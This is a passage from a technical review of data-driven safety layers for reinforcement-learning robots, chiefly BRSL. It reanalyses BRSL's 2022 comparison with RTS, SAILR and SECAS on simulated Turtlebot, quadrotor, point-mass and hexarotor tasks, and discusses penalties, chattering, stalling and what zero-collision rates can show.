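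A safety filter cannot be perfect when the robot's dynamics are unknown. Recognizing every safe action requires knowing every state the action could lead to and whether the robot could stay safe from there. A filter built only from recordings has to reject some safe actions or accept some unsafe ones. The value-based filter let some violations through, while BRSL is designed to reject any action it cannot show to be safe.

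Suppose the recordings show only that the robot in the circle example can brake at 0.8 m/s² or more. The true value is 1 m/s², but a layer with a guarantee has to use the lower one. The assumed stopping distance rises from 2 to 2.5 meters, the largest permitted radius falls to 6.54 meters and the reward drops from 3.13 to 2.93. The robot and the box are unchanged, so this loss comes entirely from uncertainty about the robot's braking.

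The theorem for perfect filters doesn't limit the loss from an almost perfect filter, which can be large. A robot 50 centimeters wide can drive through a 70-centimeter doorway with a safety margin of 9 centimeters on each side and loses no reward, but with a margin of 11 centimeters it can't fit through and loses all the reward on the other side. SAILR's bound covers imperfect filters, but it is large in this case because the filter would interrupt every policy that uses the doorway.

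### What to tell the learner about a correction

When the layer changes an action, the program can record the proposed action for training without noting the change, record the corrected action instead, or add a penalty.

With the first option, the layer is part of the environment. Oh and colleagues train their policies this way, and their theorem shows that a learner needs no further information in the long run. In the short run, the learner suffers from action aliasing, in which the layer corrects different proposals to the same action. Markgraf and colleagues show that an accurate *critic*, the network that estimates the return of each action, gives all these proposals the same value. The policy then gets no signal to move its proposals toward the safe region. They call this a flat-lining critic and note that an inaccurate critic may do less harm, because its errors can leave a slope for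 the policy to follow.

Recording the corrected action gives the learner accurate data about the robot's motion, because the robot carried out that action. But the critic is then never trained on unsafe actions, so no data support its estimates for them. In the circle task, moving outward earns more reward up to the wall, and a critic may extrapolate this trend beyond the last permitted action. The policy would then keep proposing actions that the layer has to correct. Markgraf and colleagues avoid this when they treat the layer as part of the policy, because they also evaluate the policy by its corrected actions.

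A penalty is a direct signal to the learner that its proposed action was unsafe. With a perfect safety filter and no randomness in the policy, it would not change which motion is best, because the best policy can propose safe actions itself and avoid the penalty. But a learner explores by adding random noise to its actions. If the best action lies on the edge of the safe region and the noise is symmetric, the filter corrects half of the proposals. For normally distributed noise, aiming one standard deviation inside the edge reduces the average squared correction by about 85%. A penalty can therefore train the policy to keep a distance from the edge that the filter does not require.

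Markgraf and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty in several tasks, including balancing a simulated quadrotor, where safe behavior and high reward usually coincide. In another task, a point robot had to reach a goal with at least one obstacle in the way, so the best safe route ran close to the obstacles. The table shows the average return and the average number of corrections per run, with the layer as part of the environment. TD3 and A2C are standard learning algorithms. TD3 learns a deterministic policy, while A2C learns a distribution from which it samples actions.

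| Penalty weight | Quadrotor, TD3 | Navigation, TD3 | Navigation, A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −49.4 / 194 | −34.2 / 84 | −19.5 / 57 |
| 0.1 | −49.8 / 170 | −34.2 / 86 | −22.0 / 66 |
| 0.5 | −43.8 / 64 | −32.7 / 80 | −41.3 / 97 |
| 1 | −43.3 / 66 | −39.1 / 94 | −50.2 / 100 |
| 2 | −42.8 / 46 | −48.1 / 97 | −56.1 / 100 |

For the quadrotor, stronger penalties led to fewer corrections and a higher return. Near obstacles, the strongest penalty lowered the return and increased the number of corrections. A policy that had learned to avoid the penalty would need fewer corrections, so the penalty seems to have disrupted training. Results in the navigation task varied between runs, with standard deviations of about 15 to 20, but A2C's return fell by much more than that.

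Another remedy worked better for TD3 in the navigation task. With the layer as part of the policy, Markgraf and colleagues added a term to each policy update that pulls every unsafe proposal toward its correction and leaves the reward unchanged. The average return was −51.3 without this term and −26.1 with the term at its best setting, which is better than any result for TD3 in the table. The term can move proposals only as far as the edge of the safe region. This is a disadvantage in balancing tasks, but next to an obstacle the best action is usually on the edge.

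They also prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the layer belongs to the environment or to the policy. The differences between the two options when no remedy is applied therefore come from training, and a better training method could in principle remove them.

The right penalty also depends on whether the safety layer stays on the robot after training. SAILR's policy has to be safe without the layer, so the learner needs a penalty to find out which actions the layer would have stopped. If the layer stays, as Oh and colleagues require, a penalty is optional, and near obstacles a weak penalty or none may be better.

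### Chattering and stalling at the boundary

If the policy doesn't account for the filter, control can switch back and forth between the policy and the filter at the boundary, which engineers call *chattering*. Oh and colleagues train the policy with the filter already running, so the policy receives less reward when chattering occurs and can learn to avoid it.

That works only if chattering lowers the reward enough. Suppose the layer brakes the robot on the 7-meter circle every second step and the robot speeds up in between, so its speed swings between 1.9 and 2.0 m/s. Its reward falls only from 3.5 to about 3.4. Such a small loss does little to train the learner out of chattering, even though the motors switch between braking and accelerating five times per second. If smooth motion matters, the designer has to include it in the reward, for instance as a small penalty for corrections.

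A layer that makes the smallest possible change can also bring the robot to a halt. Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Triggered Search*, analyze this for robots that follow velocity or position commands. Suppose the policy proposes to drive straight at an obstacle with speed $v$, and the layer permits only motion parallel to its surface, at some speed $w$. The squared change is

$$v^2 + w^2$$

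which is smallest at $w = 0$, so the layer stops the robot. If the policy then makes the same proposal again, the robot stays where it is. Deng and colleagues therefore add a term for the change in speed:

$$v^2 + w^2 + (w - v)^2 = 2\left(w - \tfrac{v}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}v^2$$

The minimum is now at $w = v/2$, so the robot moves along the obstacle at half its intended speed. The formula gives the same result for both directions along the surface, and the layer may choose the one that leads away from the goal.

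In a simulated maze, 77% of runs with the complete method reached the goal without a violation, compared with 50% for the same controller without protection. For a simulated robot arm, the share rose from 8.5% to 50%. These gains include the effect of the method's learned risk prediction, so they do not show how much the added term contributes.

The circle task hardly tests for stalling. A robot that drives around the circle approaches the walls at an angle, so the smallest correction removes only the motion toward the wall, and the robot keeps moving along the wall. Stalling is more likely when an obstacle stands directly between the robot and its goal, as in the navigation task by Markgraf and colleagues.

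## The comparison on Turtlebot, quadrotor, point mass and hexarotor

In 2022, Selim and colleagues compared BRSL with an unprotected learner and three other safety layers on four simulated robots. The other layers were RTS, which samples from a small family of planned trajectories; SAILR, which compares each action with a backup policy; and SECAS, the linear safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. Only BRSL avoided collisions on all four robots, and it earned the highest average reward on each.

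The comparison predates most of the methods from 2025 and 2026. It also leaves out methods that use cost budgets or learned safety values, so it only shows how BRSL ranks among safety layers of its time.

### The robots and their tasks

| Robot | Simulator | Sensors | Inputs | Steps to stop / steps planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot 3 | Gazebo | Wheel encoders, lidar with 18 beams | Forward speed 0 to 0.25 m/s, turning rate up to 0.5 rad/s either way | 6 / 8 |
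| Quadrotor | Unreal Engine 4 | Motion sensor, 16-channel lidar | Velocity up to 5 m/s in each of three directions | 10 / 11 |
| Hexarotor | Unreal Engine 4, with wind | As for the quadrotor | As for the quadrotor | 10 / 11 |
| Point mass | Equations of motion | None (state known) | Acceleration up to 1 m/s² | Not stated |

The Turtlebot and the quadrotor had to reach a goal. Each episode began at a safe place in the center of the map, with the goal and the obstacles in new random positions. The episode ended when the robot reached the goal, crashed or ran out of time. All methods chose actions ten times per second.

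In the other two tasks, the highest reward was next to an unsafe region. The point mass had to follow a circle that lay outside its permitted box. The hexarotor, a drone with six rotors, had to pass ten checkpoints in a fixed order while avoiding random obstacles in a wind of constant speed and direction.

The drones' lidar covered all horizontal directions but only a 50-degree vertical arc, so a drone could fly straight up without detecting obstacles above it. The safety proof assumes that the robot senses every obstacle, and these sensors alone could not ensure that.

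Every method used the learning algorithm TD3, which had done better than two alternatives in preliminary tests. The policies started from random weights and explored by adding gradually decreasing noise to their actions. Selim and colleagues tried having the quadrotor's policy set the rotor speeds directly, but found that velocity commands gave the fairest conditions for all methods.

### What each method knew in advance

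For BRSL, Selim and colleagues recorded 500 steps of random motion per robot, with the hexarotor in wind. BRSL also needs a noise bound, the number of steps the robot takes to stop, and the positions of the obstacles.

RTS needs a model of the robot, and SAILR needs a backup policy and an estimate of how likely that policy is to fail. The paper does not specify whether this estimate came from a trained network or from a model. The point mass has the same dynamics as in earlier studies to allow a fair comparison with methods that need a model.

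Dalal and colleagues trained SECAS on 1,000 episodes per task, but Selim and colleagues do not state how much data they gave it. If SECAS had only the same 500 steps as BRSL, it had far less data than its designers intended.

The baseline, TD3 without a safety layer, had no prior knowledge.

### Reaching the goal

In the table, "neither" is the share of runs left after subtracting arrivals and collisions. Computing times are means with standard deviations.

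| Robot and method | Goal | Collision | Neither | Mean / top speed (m/s) | Mean reward | Computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot, BRSL | 57% | 0% | 43% | 0.07 / 0.18 | 86 | 50 ± 21 |
| Turtlebot, RTS | 52% | 0% | 48% | 0.05 / 0.15 | 78 | 101 ± 61 |
| Turtlebot, SAILR | 48% | 7.3% | 45% | 0.07 / 0.17 | 68 | 31 ± 11 |
| Turtlebot, SECAS | 53% | 0% | 47% | 0.06 / 0.15 | 66 | 22 ± 15 |
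| Turtlebot, baseline | 42% | 48% | 10% | 0.08 / 0.18 | 63 | 10 ± 10 |
| Quadrotor, BRSL | 76% | 0% | 24% | 3.6 / 7.9 | 82 | 60 ± 20 |
| Quadrotor, RTS | 66% | 0% | 34% | 3.3 / 7.8 | 73 | 261 ± 141 |
| Quadrotor, SAILR | 61% | 9.2% | 30% | 3.7 / 7.9 | 61 | 45 ± 21 |
| Quadrotor, SECAS | 59% | 0% | 41% | 3.2 / 7.8 | 68 | 40 ± 34 |
| Quadrotor, baseline | 54% | 59% | – | 3.7 / 7.9 | 57 | 21 ± 30 |

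An episode can end only in a collision, at the goal or at the time limit, so the remaining BRSL runs must have timed out. This happened in 43% of runs on the Turtlebot and 24% on the quadrotor. On the Turtlebot, BRSL's collision rate was 48 percentage points lower than the baseline's, but its arrival rate was only 15 points higher, so its timeout rate was 33 points higher.

The time-outs may have occurred because BRSL failed to find a safe plan and left the robot standing still. The policy may also have taken detours or been too slow, since the Turtlebot averaged only 0.07 m/s, or about 4 meters per minute. Random obstacles may have blocked the way to some goals. The paper doesn't give the time limit or the share of steps in which the robot fell back on an earlier plan, so it is unclear which of these caused the time-outs.

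On the Turtlebot, 81% of the baseline's crash-free runs reached the goal, a higher share than with any safety layer. This comparison favors the baseline, because its crash-free runs were probably the ones with easier obstacle layouts.

The quadrotor baseline's goal and crash rates add up to 113%. A run cannot both reach the goal and crash, so the two rates cannot both be right if they describe the same runs. One may be a misprint, or they may come from different runs, for example if collisions were counted during training and arrivals afterwards. If the goal rate of 54% is correct, at most 46% of those runs can have crashed.

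On the quadrotor, SECAS had the lowest mean speed and the most time-outs of the safety layers. This may be because a one-step method needs a large distance limit for a fast drone.

### Following a path beside an unsafe region

| Robot and method | Collision | Mean / top speed (m/s) | Mean reward | Computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, BRSL | 0% | 0.76 / 2.00 | 118 | 30 ± 10 |
| Point mass, RTS | 0% | 0.72 / 1.89 | 93 | 60 ± 20 |
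| Point mass, SAILR | 4.9% | 0.78 / 2.00 | 88 | 20 ± 10 |
| Point mass, SECAS | 0% | 0.68 / 1.74 | 78 | 16 ± 9 |
| Point mass, baseline | 11.4% | 0.86 / 2.00 | 73 | 9 ± 1 |
| Hexarotor, BRSL | 0% | 3.81 / 8.4 | 84 | 72 ± 35 |
| Hexarotor, RTS | 2% | 3.4 / 8.1 | 78 | 291 ± 157 |
| Hexarotor, SAILR | 14% | 3.84 / 8.2 | 69 | 68 ± 22 |
| Hexarotor, SECAS | 7% | 3.1 / 7.95 | 62 | 49 ± 29 |
| Hexarotor, baseline | 63% | 3.94 / 8.7 | 57 | 33 ± 28 |

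On the point mass, BRSL's reward was 62% higher than the baseline's, and its mean speed was 12% lower. Crashes alone are unlikely to explain the difference in reward. If every baseline run with a crash had scored zero, the other runs would have averaged about 82 points, still well below BRSL's 118. To explain the whole difference, the runs with a crash would have had to average about −277 points, but the published reward formula contains no crash penalty.

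The rest of the difference must come from where the robots drove and in which direction, since the reward depends on both. If all runs had the same length, BRSL received about 1.8 times as much reward per meter as the baseline. The unprotected baseline could have taken any path that BRSL allowed, so its lower reward came mostly from failing to learn a better one.

Selim and colleagues concluded from this task that BRSL is not overly conservative. BRSL's learner earned more reward than the learners using the rival layers, but the scores don't measure how much reward BRSL gives up, because nobody calculated the best safe return. Readers cannot calculate it either, because the paper leaves out the dimensions of the box and the circle.

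BRSL's mean speed of 0.76 m/s, out of a possible 2 m/s, does not settle the question, because even a perfect controller has to drive slowly in a small box. With a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², the fastest possible speed on a circle with a radius of 1 meter is 1 m/s.

RTS and SECAS also collided in the hexarotor task. The paper's text says that neither method collided, but this is true only for the other three robots.

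The wind may explain the difference, because a steady wind suits BRSL well. The linear model behind BRSL's reachable sets includes a constant term, which can represent a steady push, and the recordings came from the same conditions. The linear safety model in SECAS has no such term, so it cannot represent a push that is the same for every action.

Selim and colleagues do not say whether the model and tracking errors that RTS relies on included the wind. If the wind was left out, the 2% collision rate mainly reflects an inaccurate model, and RTS might have avoided these collisions with a better one. Gusts, or wind from a different direction than in the recordings, would have been a harder test for BRSL.

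The hexarotor table has no equivalent of the goal rate, such as the share of runs that passed all ten checkpoints. But BRSL's mean speed was 3.81 m/s, so it did not avoid collisions by hovering.

### Computing time and the control period

At ten actions per second, a method has 100 milliseconds for each decision. BRSL's average computing time was below this limit for every robot, but only narrowly for the hexarotor. If its computing times followed a normal distribution, about one decision in five would take longer than 100 milliseconds on the hexarotor, one in 40 on the quadrotor and one in 130 on the Turtlebot.

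Such delays should not cause a collision in the simulation, because BRSL then continues the previous safe plan, but they can reduce the reward.

RTS took longer than 100 milliseconds on average for every robot except the point mass, and almost three times that on the hexarotor. It can still be used, because it plans a complete maneuver that lasts several seconds and could choose a new plan every few steps instead of every step. The paper does not explain how the simulation handled decisions that took too long.

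Subtracting the baseline's computing time gives a rough estimate of the time the safety layer adds. For BRSL, this is about 40 milliseconds on the Turtlebot, the quadrotor and the hexarotor, and 21 milliseconds on the point mass. For RTS, it is 91 milliseconds on the Turtlebot, 240 on the quadrotor and 258 on the hexarotor. These numbers support the claim by Selim and colleagues that BRSL's computing time depends mainly on the amount of recorded data, which was the same for every robot, while RTS's computing time grows with the number of state variables.

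All times come from a desktop computer with an Intel i5 processor and an RTX 3060 graphics card. A small robot would have to carry comparable hardware, use a remote computer or accept longer computing times.

### What zero collisions can show

The paper does not report how many test runs or training seeds it used to calculate each percentage. Without the number of runs, readers cannot tell how strongly a collision rate of zero supports a claim of safety. After $n$ independent runs without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Zero collisions in 100 runs are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 runs with a rate of up to about 0.3%. SAILR's collision rate of 7.3% on the Turtlebot cannot come from exactly 100 runs, because the number of collisions must be whole, but the actual number of runs cannot be determined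 from this rate.

The missing run counts also matter for the ranking. On the Turtlebot, BRSL reached the goal in 57% of runs and SECAS in 53%. This difference would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only with about 1,200 runs per method. The ten-point lead over RTS on the quadrotor would need only about 160 runs per method. On the hexarotor, a collision rate of 2% might mean two crashes in 100 runs. Even if BRSL's true collision rate were 1%, it would have a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a crash.

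Repeated test runs of one trained policy are not enough to show how reliable a method is, because training again with another random seed might produce a much better or worse policy. Wagener and colleagues trained SAILR with ten seeds on the point robot and eight on the half-cheetah, and Dalal and colleagues used ten seeds per task. The comparison therefore provides less evidence of its reliability than the papers that introduced two of the competing methods.

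Even many runs without a collision would be weak evidence for BRSL's guarantee, because SECAS, which has no comparable guarantee, also had no collisions on three of the four robots. Those tasks were evidently easy enough for a method to avoid collisions without a proof. The hexarotor task separated the methods better, but it is only one task with one kind of wind.

Selim and colleagues set up the other methods themselves, and the paper does not list the settings they used. This matters most for SAILR, where a lower intervention threshold might have prevented some of the collisions, though perhaps with less reward. The SECAS result similarly depends on how much braking distance the designer leaves. The team did include an expert on RTS, Shreyas Kousik, who co-wrote both the RTS and BRSL papers.

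The comparison also has no version of BRSL with one part removed. BRSL differs from the other methods in its reachable sets, its gradient adjustment and the neural networks that predict several steps ahead, and any of these could explain the higher reward. Testing a version that keeps the reachable sets but brakes whenever a plan is unsafe would show how much the gradient adjustment contributes.

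### The same robots in a second study

Later that year, a partly overlapping team tested a different safety layer on the Turtlebot and the quadrotor. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022) again compute reachable sets from recorded motion, but use an optimizer to find the safe plan whose first action is closest to the one the policy proposed. They criticize BRSL for ignoring how far its corrections move an action from the policy's choice.

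This comparison leaves out BRSL and RTS but again includes SAILR, SECAS and unprotected TD3, so it shows how much the same methods' scores can change between two sets of experiments. The table gives the goal rate, collision rate and mean reward.

| Robot and method | BRSL study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot, SAILR | 48% / 7.3% / 68 | 50% / 4.9% / 69 |
| Turtlebot, SECAS | 53% / 0% / 66 | 53% / 0% / 66 |
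| Turtlebot, baseline | 42% / 48% / 63 | 38% / 17% / 58 |
| Quadrotor, SAILR | 61% / 9.2% / 61 | 60% / 5.6% / 78 |
| Quadrotor, SECAS | 59% / 0% / 68 | 61% / 0% / 72 |
| Quadrotor, baseline | 54% / 59% / 57 | 46% / 22% / 63 |

The baseline's collision rate fell by almost two thirds on both robots, although the learning algorithm and the simulators were the same. Its goal rate fell too, so many more runs must have timed out. On the Turtlebot, 45% of the baseline's runs timed out, compared with 10% before. These runs timed out without a safety layer, so part of BRSL's 43% time-out rate may also have come from the task or the learner.

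On the quadrotor, SECAS also went from earning 7 points more than SAILR in the first study to 6 points less in the second. SAILR's reward rose by 17 points between the studies, more than BRSL's lead over RTS on either robot (8 and 9 points). The reward scales may differ between the studies, but that would not explain why the order changed. Small differences in reward are therefore weak evidence for a ranking.

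In both studies, SECAS had no collisions, SAILR had a few and the baseline had the most. The team's new method had the highest reward and goal rate both times.

The new method reached the goal in 55% of Turtlebot runs and 68% of quadrotor runs, compared with 57% and 76% for BRSL. Its mean rewards were 84 and 86, compared with BRSL's 86 and 82. These numbers do not show which method is better, because the changed conditions had greatly altered the baseline's results. The new method was slower, at about 80 milliseconds per decision on both robots.

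The method also had no collisions, although its proof assumes linear dynamics and the Turtlebot's motion is not linear. This is another reason not to treat zero collisions as confirmation of a theorem.

### Later tests of the ranking

No one appears to have independently replicated the 2022 comparison or used BRSL as a baseline in a later study, even though the code is online. *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites both BRSL and RTS. Hafez and colleagues reused parts of BRSL with a language model as the planner, so their work does not test the ranking.

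Even studies of the same problem use different baselines. *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (2024) tests its methods on a vehicle with slipping wheels and a four-legged robot, and compares them with a learned model of the dynamics and two ways of learning a safety value. It measures the size of the safe set that each method obtains at confidence levels of 99% and 99.9%. This size is a better measure of conservatism than mean reward because it does not depend on how well a policy has learned its task.

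The evidence for BRSL's lead over RTS therefore comes from a single set of experiments. Other groups have found evidence for some of the other results. Oh and colleagues also found that a learner with a safety layer can get more reward than an unprotected one on a circle task, as BRSL did on the point mass. However, their best layer had a simulator, whereas BRSL had 500 recorded steps.

SECAS's good safety record has not held up as well. In the Safety Gym tests by Zhao and colleagues, the same linear layer did worse than no protection on most tasks. Their own violation-free method earned 95% ± 9% of the reward of other leading safe learning methods, according to the 2025 journal version. So a method without violations does not always earn the most reward, although BRSL did in 2022.

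Newer studies of similar robots also report their tests in more detail. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) runs 100 simulated trials for each combination of policy, filter and scene. A trial succeeds if the robot gets within 1 meter of the goal in 50 seconds without a collision. The paper divides failures into collisions with a person, collisions with fixed objects and time-outs. The same breakdown is needed to interpret BRSL's 57% goal rate.

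For a simulated quadrotor, *CALOS* (2026) compares six controllers over 200 episodes on three trajectories. Two of the trajectories, including a 1-meter-radius circle, did not occur in training, and the drone started them far from the intended path. An average sideways error above 20 centimeters counts as a failure. A similar test for BRSL would be to collect data from the hexarotor in one wind and fly it in another.

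All four robots in the 2022 comparison were simulated. Derajić has since tested learned safety filters on a real ground robot among ten randomly arranged cylindrical obstacles. The filter checked the current state 200 times per second, while a competing controller that planned ahead ran 20 times per second. In one run, the filter's safety value briefly became negative and only an additional safety margin prevented a collision while the filter steered the robot back to safety, a near miss that collision rates would not show.
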